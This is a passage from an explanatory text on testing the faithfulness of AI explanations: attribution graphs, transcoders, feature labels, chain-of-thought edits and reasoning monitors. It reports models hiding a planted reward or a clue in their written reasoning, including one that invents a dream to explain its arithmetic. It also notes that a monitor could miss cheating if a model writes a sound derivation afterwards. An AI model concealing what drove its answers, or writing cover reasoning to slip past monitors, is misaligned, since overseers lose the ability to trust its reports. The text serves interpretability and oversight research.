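These zeros aren't quite comparable to the 40–90% of cases in which Young's reasoning models acknowledged a hint, even though both experiments adapted the same design. The experiments used different models, and a chain of thought covers the whole path to an answer, while each NLA description covers one activation at one position. Descriptions from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint, and Denamganaï tested only one NLA for each model. The probe also had an advantage, because it learned from examples where he already knew whether the hint had mattered.

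He also tried an activation oracle for Gemma, which revealed little more. He used only the general prompt "Describe this text.", so it might have done better with a direct question about the hint. But that question would also have given away what to look for, which is the problem with the electronic locks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a planted reward. In instructions placed before the user's message, they told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward. The user then asked for an odd number. Claude always gave an odd number without the instructions, but with them it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions, which also suggested that Claude suspected a test.

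Small changes to the prompt altered Claude's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result on the public version of the model. The rule about even numbers was also in the prompt, so a description that mentions it might show only that the activation contains the rule, not that the rule caused the answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the activation and see whether Claude gives a different number.

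## Tests that intervene on the model or its explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made that change with the NLA itself. At one token in the instructions, its descriptions clearly mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in those descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. A push in a random direction had a smaller effect.

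An explanation is a claim about causes, so intervention is the strongest common test of its faithfulness. The probe in the hint experiment detected information about whether the hint had mattered, but a probe can detect information that the rest of the model never uses. An intervention changes one part and keeps the rest fixed. If the output changes as the explanation predicts, the model is probably using something in that part.

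A change in the output is weak evidence of what the altered part normally does, because a large enough change to a network's activations in almost any direction will disrupt it. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of random changes, or predict a specific new output in advance. An intervention can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, where it may behave abnormally. Researchers can also miss a part that matters, because another part may take over when they disable it.

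### Deleting parts of an image

For attribution maps, the usual intervention is to blank out pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and record how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful. Deleting or restoring pixels in random order gives a baseline.

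A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may collapse for that reason or because the holes hide the dog.

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these causes in 2019 by retraining the network. They blanked out the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, any loss of accuracy should mostly reflect lost information. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, retrained networks correctly classified more than 60% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Networks trained on intact images did far worse on such altered images, so much of the fall in accuracy in an ordinary deletion test can come from the holes.

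Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did no more damage than removing random ones. Two variants of SmoothGrad did clearly better than random, though SmoothGrad itself did not.

But the map was meant to explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose the original network recognised dogs by their faces, and the map correctly highlighted the faces. With the faces removed, a new network could learn to use tails and be just as accurate, so the faithful map would fail the test. The blanked-out area might also have the outline of a dog, which would give the new network another clue. Retraining therefore shows which pixels hold information that is hard to replace. To find out what a particular network used, an overseer still has to intervene on that network, with inputs as natural as possible, for instance by replacing the grass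 behind a dog with sand.

### Editing the chain of thought

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard interventions on written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, or paraphrased the model's text. If the answer is the same after a cut, the model didn't need the rest of the text. If the answer is the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may not be using its written steps. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries hidden information, which rewording would destroy.

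*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning on many tasks. In 2024, Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment on three families of models and questioned what it measured. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with or without its reasoning, so it appears to ignore that reasoning. After Bentham and colleagues corrected for such answer preferences, small models looked far less unfaithful, and the measure closely followed accuracy.

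If a model's answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have read the text carefully enough to notice and correct the error. Xin cites a study in which larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones when researchers put errors into the models' mathematical reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared when a model settles on an answer with when its text reveals one. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model read the text so far and either name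 the answer it indicated or report that it didn't indicate one yet.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could name an answer. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues scored the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means the text and the internal state advanced at about the same rate.

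| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The researchers call the mismatch performative reasoning, but a person who has a hunch and then checks it would show the same pattern without pretending. However, stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. For monitoring, this means that a long derivation of an easy answer may not have produced that answer.

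Some of the text did reflect what was happening inside the model. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. The evidence was inconsistent on whether these statements and shifts happened at the same time, so a written "wait" is better evidence that the model was unsure about the question than that it changed its mind at that moment.

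Xin used a task that requires models to write out their steps. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the whole arrangement after each one. If the boxes hold A, B, C, D, swapping the first two gives B, A, C, D, and then swapping the middle two gives B, C, A, D. Xin changed one written arrangement, for example from B, A, C, D to D, A, C, B, and let the model continue. A model that relies on its text will then finish with D, C, A, B, while one that has worked out the answer internally will still finish with B, C, A, D.

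The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97–100% of the time. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same trend. Much of this trend reflects skill, since a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an altered arrangement forward. Across all 25 models, how often a model followed the altered step correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of its written steps. But larger models still followed the altered step more often when Xin counted only the problems each model had solved correctly up to that step.

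Without written steps, even the largest models were at chance on problems with four or more swaps. This may explain why the trend is the opposite of the one Lanham and colleagues found. A larger model can do more in a single pass, so it needs its written reasoning for fewer questions. But when a task is too long for a single pass, a more capable model makes better use of its written reasoning. The result supports Emmons and colleagues' argument about necessary reasoning, though only for one artificial task and for models far smaller than the most capable ones.

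The models corrected the false arrangement in at most 6% of runs, even though the prompt still contained the swaps they needed to do so. So reasoning that a model really uses can lead it to a wrong answer. The reasoning can also be incomplete, because a model could follow every step it writes without mentioning a hint that influenced one of them.

### Building and testing an attribution graph

To intervene inside a model, researchers need some idea of which parts to change. An attribution graph, like the one of Claude's addition, can provide this. Lindsey and colleagues built one for a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude correctly answers "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

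The work starts with a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the original neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They left out easy tokens by testing only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

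The researchers then adapt the replacement to a single prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real neurons' output, they add the difference back as an error node. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. The adapted replacement matches the original exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the error nodes, which make up for whatever the transcoder misses. Even a useless transcoder would match exactly if the error nodes were large enough, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

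Next come the arrows. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active the first feature is and wₛₜ is the weight that connects it to the second. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so anyone tracing an influence back to one has to stop there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this reduces the graph's completeness for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for, with both error nodes and deleted nodes counted as missing.

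| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is a trade-off between readability and faithfulness within a single explanation. The published diagrams leave out even more, and the researchers don't measure how much that loses.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas drive features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld call such a graph a hypothesis until an intervention tests it.

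When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. They then built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features in it. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model is unlikely to have produced the capital of California, so this is strong evidence that Claude can use these features to get from a state to its capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but some of these swaps required activating the new features more strongly.

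Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer necessarily agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in Claude's output. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. To suppress a feature, both teams make its activation negative, which never happens in normal use.

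A broader test compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first feature off in the model. The correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers, as small errors built up.

Graphs can also leave out important steps in the computation. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking the correct option, but it didn't show how Claude identified that option, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. In another case, Claude refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual prompts, which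 are often the ones an overseer most wants to investigate. Gaps like these help explain why only about a quarter of prompts gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight.

### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output without working the way the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The original layer replaces each of its inputs with its absolute value, using two neurons per input:

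|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, make up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that activated on the whole pattern and produced the whole output. This reduces the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three, but nothing in the original layer corresponds to that feature.

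The original layer's and the transcoder's outputs match on the repeated pattern, so comparing them would not reveal the problem, but a small intervention would. Slightly lowering the first input lowers only the first output of the original layer, whereas the transcoder's new feature lowers the first three outputs together. A graph built from this transcoder would wrongly show the first input contributing to the second output.

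Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs, so that it responds to small changes as the original does. In the toy example, this mostly removed the false feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models and found that, in late layers, their derivatives matched the original's less well than those of a simpler stand-in that keeps only some of the original neurons. The gap was 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

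*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a fault in the kind of transcoder used for Claude. The test network computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d, making the two comparisons in one layer and combining them in the next. The cross-layer transcoder gave perfect outputs but went straight from the inputs to the final result, skipping the second step. Once one of its features is active, writing to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, so the penalty is lower for a few early features than for a chain of them.

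This bias hides intermediate steps, so it can't explain why a Texas step appeared in the Dallas graph. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because it could partly be a shortcut that the transcoder introduced. An overseer who sees a graph without intermediate steps shouldn't conclude that the model memorised the answer.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, provide a statistical guarantee for ordinary SAEs. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and measure the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. Apart from an allowance for the limited number of test texts, the guarantee is:

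R(M) ≤ R(SAE) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's loss and R(SAE) is the loss with the reconstruction in place. ε is the average change in loss per text, and η is the share of texts that need a feature the researchers hadn't seen when they set up the test. Each of those texts is assigned the largest possible change in loss, Δ. An SAE passes if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

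Llama's own loss was 5.3 bits. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the loss rose to 15.7 bits, and the model's top token matched the original only 0.8% of the time. With the reconstruction at layer 30, the loss was 6.2 bits and the top token matched 67% of the time. The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of data, while those at layer 20 and later could. The differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2 Small.

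The test is easy to pass, since uniform guessing is a very poor predictor. Failure may also be partly due to the test, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, whether or not the SAE was trained that way. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's guarantee covers only predictions, and they don't claim that the features mean or cause anything. The figures are still a useful warning that, in early layers, features with sensible labels can come from a reconstruction that the rest of the model can't use.

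### Do labelled features carry the concept?

A neuron labelled "years" might fire whenever a text mentions a year but not help the model work with years. In their 2023 audit of OpenAI's labels, discussed earlier, Huang and colleagues tested separately when neurons fired and what effect they had. They checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts that mention its concept and on no others. They also inserted a neuron's activity from one text into the model's run on another, to see whether the concept carried over to the output. Even for the labels GPT-4 was most confident in, they found high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

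Superposition may explain part of that failure, since replacing one neuron will do little if the model spreads the concept over many. SAE features should do better.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tried this with GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features of an SAE fired strongly for one name and hardly at all for others, so they would have been easy to label. Removing one of them reduced the score of its name by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.7 for the right name over the wrong one. The features therefore affected the names they stood for. But the model still chose the right name 98% of the time when fifteen of them were removed at once.

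One possible reason is that the model has backup mechanisms. When Wang and colleagues first mapped how GPT-2 Small does this task, they found parts that contribute little until researchers disable the main ones, and then take over. It may also be that most of the information was never in these features, which explained only 31% of the variance in the activation. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

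Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56). This is a problem for labelling, because sharply selective features are the easiest to label. The features' effects also weakened substantially when Munigety used unfamiliar names or different wording, even where the features fired as before. The evidence comes from one small model and one task, but it suggests that a feature can be useful for detecting a behaviour without being useful for controlling it. An overseer might use a "deception" feature to find passages worth reading, but shouldn't expect turning it off to stop the model from deceiving anyone.

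Interventions can also make an SAE look better than it is, since a partly random SAE did as well as a trained one at the causal editing described earlier.

### Rewriting a description

With an NLA, a person can specify the intervention in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

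The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. As with the reward, they had the reconstructor convert both versions and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to Claude's activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version of the line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the successes were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

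The experiment shows that the activation at the line break affects a word several words later, and that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in the activation with roughly the intended effect. The experiment is weaker evidence that the original description was faithful, because the reconstructor would presumably produce a similar change if someone who had never seen the activation wrote about a rabbit and then changed it to a mouse. Running the same edit on an invented description would show how much the NLA's own text contributed.

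The edit also leaves most of the description untested. The original included a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Both stayed the same in the edited version, so they largely cancelled out when the researchers took the difference. A successful edit therefore supports only the edited claim. For a similar reason, Šekrst and Geld separate identifying an activation from explaining it.

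The failures also don't prove that Claude had no plan to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be preserved too poorly in the reconstruction.

They also acknowledge that the push may simply have made Claude more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The reward experiment avoids this problem, because changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't mention odd numbers. But Claude also gives odd numbers when it has no instructions about a reward, so a push that erased the reward would have had the same effect as one that made Claude expect a penalty. A more informative edit would change the description so that only multiples of ten earn the reward. If Claude then began to answer with numbers like 20 and 70, erasing the reward couldn't explain the change.

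## Tests of whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Most people who oversee an AI system can't edit its activations, but they can check whether an explanation helps them predict what the system will do. The test compares how well two observers, one with the explanation and one without, predict the model's behaviour or detect something it has done. If the observer with the explanation does better, the explanation is useful for that purpose.

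Predicting a model's behaviour is a weaker standard than faithfulness. Someone who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth can still predict tomorrow's sunrise to the minute. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would also pass, because the nicer-looking ones accompanied the right answers. The standard still isn't trivial, because the explanation must help an observer predict better than a second observer who doesn't see it, and much of what a model does is easy to guess without any explanation.

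### Scoring a label by simulation

An early large test of this kind came with OpenAI's 2023 labels for GPT-2's neurons. For each token in some new passages, GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activation from the label alone. The score, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, is the correlation between the predicted activations pᵢ and the actual ones aᵢ:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

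Here p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Researchers still use this score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a language model to predict activations on a scale from 0 to 10 and correlates the predictions with the real activations, and *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the correlation as its measure of faithfulness. But the score measures only how well a label predicts the neuron's activations, and the neuron may have little influence on what the model writes.

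The result depends heavily on which tokens are in the test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues audited a neuron labelled "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The invented numbers below show how the score would work for such a neuron.

| Token | Predicted from the label | Actual |
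|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 |
| Wednesday, in another sentence | 10 | 8 |
| evening | 0 | 0 |
| every | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 10 | 0 |
| Philadelphia | 0 | 9 |

For the first four tokens, the numerator is 90 and the denominator is √(100 × 83), or about 91, so the label's score is 0.99. For all six tokens, the numerator is 45 and the denominator is √(150 × 123.5), or about 136, so the score drops to 0.33.

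One of OpenAI's tests used five random passages, and the other added five in which the neuron fired most strongly. Random passages are typical of the model's input, but the neuron may not fire in any of the five. Adding the second five solves this problem, but according to *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), the test then penalises a label more for predicting too little activity than for predicting too much, so it tends to accept labels that are too broad.

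Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the test can reveal this only if at least one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand mentions it, the chance that a sample of five includes such a passage is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. EleutherAI expects the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

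Huang and colleagues took 300 of the few labels that had scored at least 0.8 and wrote sentences to test them for both kinds of error. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire. Within this group, labels with higher scores weren't more accurate (correlation −0.1), though the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, would make a relationship hard to detect.

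The audit counted any activity above zero as firing, which is a strict test for labels based on a neuron's strongest activations. But someone who uses the neuron as an alarm also needs to know about its weaker activity to judge how often it will give false alarms.

### The same meaning in another script

OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested SAE labels for this weakness using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one script to the other without loss, leaving the language, wording and meaning unchanged.

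Karne ran 300 sentences and their paraphrases through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The two texts share only their meaning, so these features probably respond to meaning. Karne then kept the features whose automatic labels described a topic and counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

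| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Features chosen using labels from a second language model gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the failures come from the features rather than the labeller.

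The gap between English and Serbian is probably overestimated, because Karne chose features that had already fired on English and Russian. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The test also covered only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

The features did follow meaning to some extent. Karne compared the features active for each pair of texts, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed and 0.50 when only the language changed. It was still 0.39 when all three changed, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

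Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of writing that the model saw most often in training. English accounts for over 40% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. If the same pattern holds for a feature labelled "deception", an auditor who checked it only in English could miss deception in Serbian, and the label would not indicate this limitation.

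### Structured labels and statistical guarantees

Part of the trouble with labels is that ordinary language is loose. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, had a language model write labels in a small formal language instead. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. A feature that fires on afternoon and evening times might get this description:

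`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

In automatic tests, these descriptions were about as accurate as free-text labels and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. When the labelling model received different samples of passages for the same feature, it wrote identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the free-text methods. This consistency makes it easier to notice when two features have the same function.

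Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one similar phrase that wouldn't. The experts did at least as well with the structured descriptions as with the free-text labels for 9 of the 12 features. For the feature above, everyone who read the structured description included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the free-text label took it to mean any time in the evening.

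A precise format can't make up for a poorly chosen category, though. One feature fired on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but the labelling model described it as the field "musician", which would wrongly include the word "guitarist". A structured version of "Olympic athletes" would also have misled a reader about Cyrillic Serbian.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how many examples are needed before a neuron's label should be trusted, for methods that choose the label from a fixed list of concepts. These methods compare each concept with the neuron on a sample of inputs and pick the best match. With a long list, a wrong concept might be the best match by chance.

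Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree. For a list of k concepts and a sample of n inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every concept's score in the sample is within r of its true score, where

r = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

The chosen concept is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen concept is at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best.

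But accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts. If a neuron fires on one image in a thousand and an unrelated concept appears in a different one in a thousand, they agree on 99.8% of images because both are usually absent. Recall is a stricter score. It measures how often the neuron fires on images that contain the concept. Only those images count towards n, and a sample of 10,000 would have about ten of them. That makes r about 0.73, far too large to be useful. An overseer looking for signs of rare behaviour would face the same shortage of examples.

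Yan and colleagues also propose giving each neuron a set of possible labels. A program draws 100 samples from the original images, allowing repeats, and labels the neuron using each sample. It then adds labels to the set, starting with the most common, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results. The researchers can calculate a minimum probability that the set includes the right concept, provided that concept is on the original list and matches the neuron better than every other concept by a known margin.

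Some neurons, such as the one that responded to both academic citations and Korean text, have no single right concept. The guarantees also assume a random sample of the inputs that matter, so for a language model, a guarantee based on English text wouldn't cover Serbian. Yan and colleagues tested the guarantees on image classifiers.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

An explanation that a model writes about its own answer should help predict how the model will answer a similar question. This is more useful than predicting what activates one component, as a label does. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

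In one task, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, saw the description and the decision, then tried to predict what the first model would decide about a similar patient. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

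NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement an explanation brings in the accuracy of predicting a model's behaviour, divided by the largest improvement possible. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. An explanation that doesn't help scores 0, and a misleading one has a negative score.

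The similar patients came from real datasets and differed from the originals in at most two characteristics, such as age or blood pressure. Very different patients would have tested the predictor's knowledge of what the first model had learned about medicine, and random edits could have produced medically implausible patients. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of cases in total, covering health, business, income and moral dilemmas, with five predictors.

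Explanations from each of the 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11–37%. Using the models' reasoning traces in place of their explanations led to the same conclusion. The average NSG varied widely by subject and was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would again choose not to.

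Some failures are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, an ideal predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of 91%, while the model's explanations had an NSG of 35%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If the original explanations contained self-knowledge, they should have been more useful than these substitutes.

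| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own reasons that an outside model lacks. In the table, the substitutes also gave roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of the gain came from reasons that another capable model would have given too. Those reasons may well be the true ones, since the models learned from similar text and may decide in similar ways. But an explanation can raise the NSG a good deal without containing any information specific to the model it explains.

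This test has the advantage of not depending on tricking the model. Mayne and colleagues point out that hint experiments become less informative as newer models stop falling for the hints, whereas any model's answers should change when the relevant facts change. So far, the main results cover only questions with two possible answers.

### Detecting what a model leaves out

A monitor often needs only to detect whether the model did one particular thing, which is a narrower task than predicting the model's next answer. It may work even if the model's account is incomplete or false.

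METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems they had failed to solve in ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that would be hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright, while others required some work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

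METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then wonder what 16 plus 7 is and answer 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because the model invents a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it includes all the arithmetic.

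The models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. When a clue was too complex to use without writing anything down, METR found only three possible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs. This strongly supports Emmons and colleagues' argument that a model has to show its reasoning when it can't do the task without writing.

METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without telling it whether there had been a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without one. It did about as well on clues that the models could use without any written reasoning. Presumably the correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when nothing in the reasoning leads to it, whatever source the model gives for it.

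This task may have been easier than many real monitoring tasks. The runs in which models used clues came from problems they couldn't solve, whereas the runs without clues came from problems they could sometimes solve. The detector could therefore do well by recognising failed mathematics. If a model could solve the problem but took the answer from a clue to save effort, it might write a sound derivation afterwards, and the detector would have much less evidence to use. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

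If cheating is rare in use, most of the detector's alarms would also be false, even at the error rates found in the laboratory. If a model cheated in 100 out of 100,000 runs, a detector with METR's rates would catch 99 of these and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. The detector could still be very useful as a first filter, but an alarm is not proof of cheating.

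Researchers measure monitorability in several ways. Meek and colleagues use a measure that, as Li and colleagues describe it, combines faithfulness with verbosity. Guan and colleagues measure monitors' performance directly in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026). Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's errors into those caused by information missing from the reasoning and those where the monitor fails to use information that is present. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable if a particular monitor detects it more accurately than a baseline does on new cases.

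A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may beat random guessing because it also sees the model's final answer or actions. To find out what the reasoning contributes, researchers need to compare this monitor with one that sees everything except the reasoning.

### Two cases that separate faithfulness from monitorability

Li and colleagues' two experiments, introduced at the start, show how much a monitor's success can depend on things other than faithfulness. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, searched computer code for security holes.

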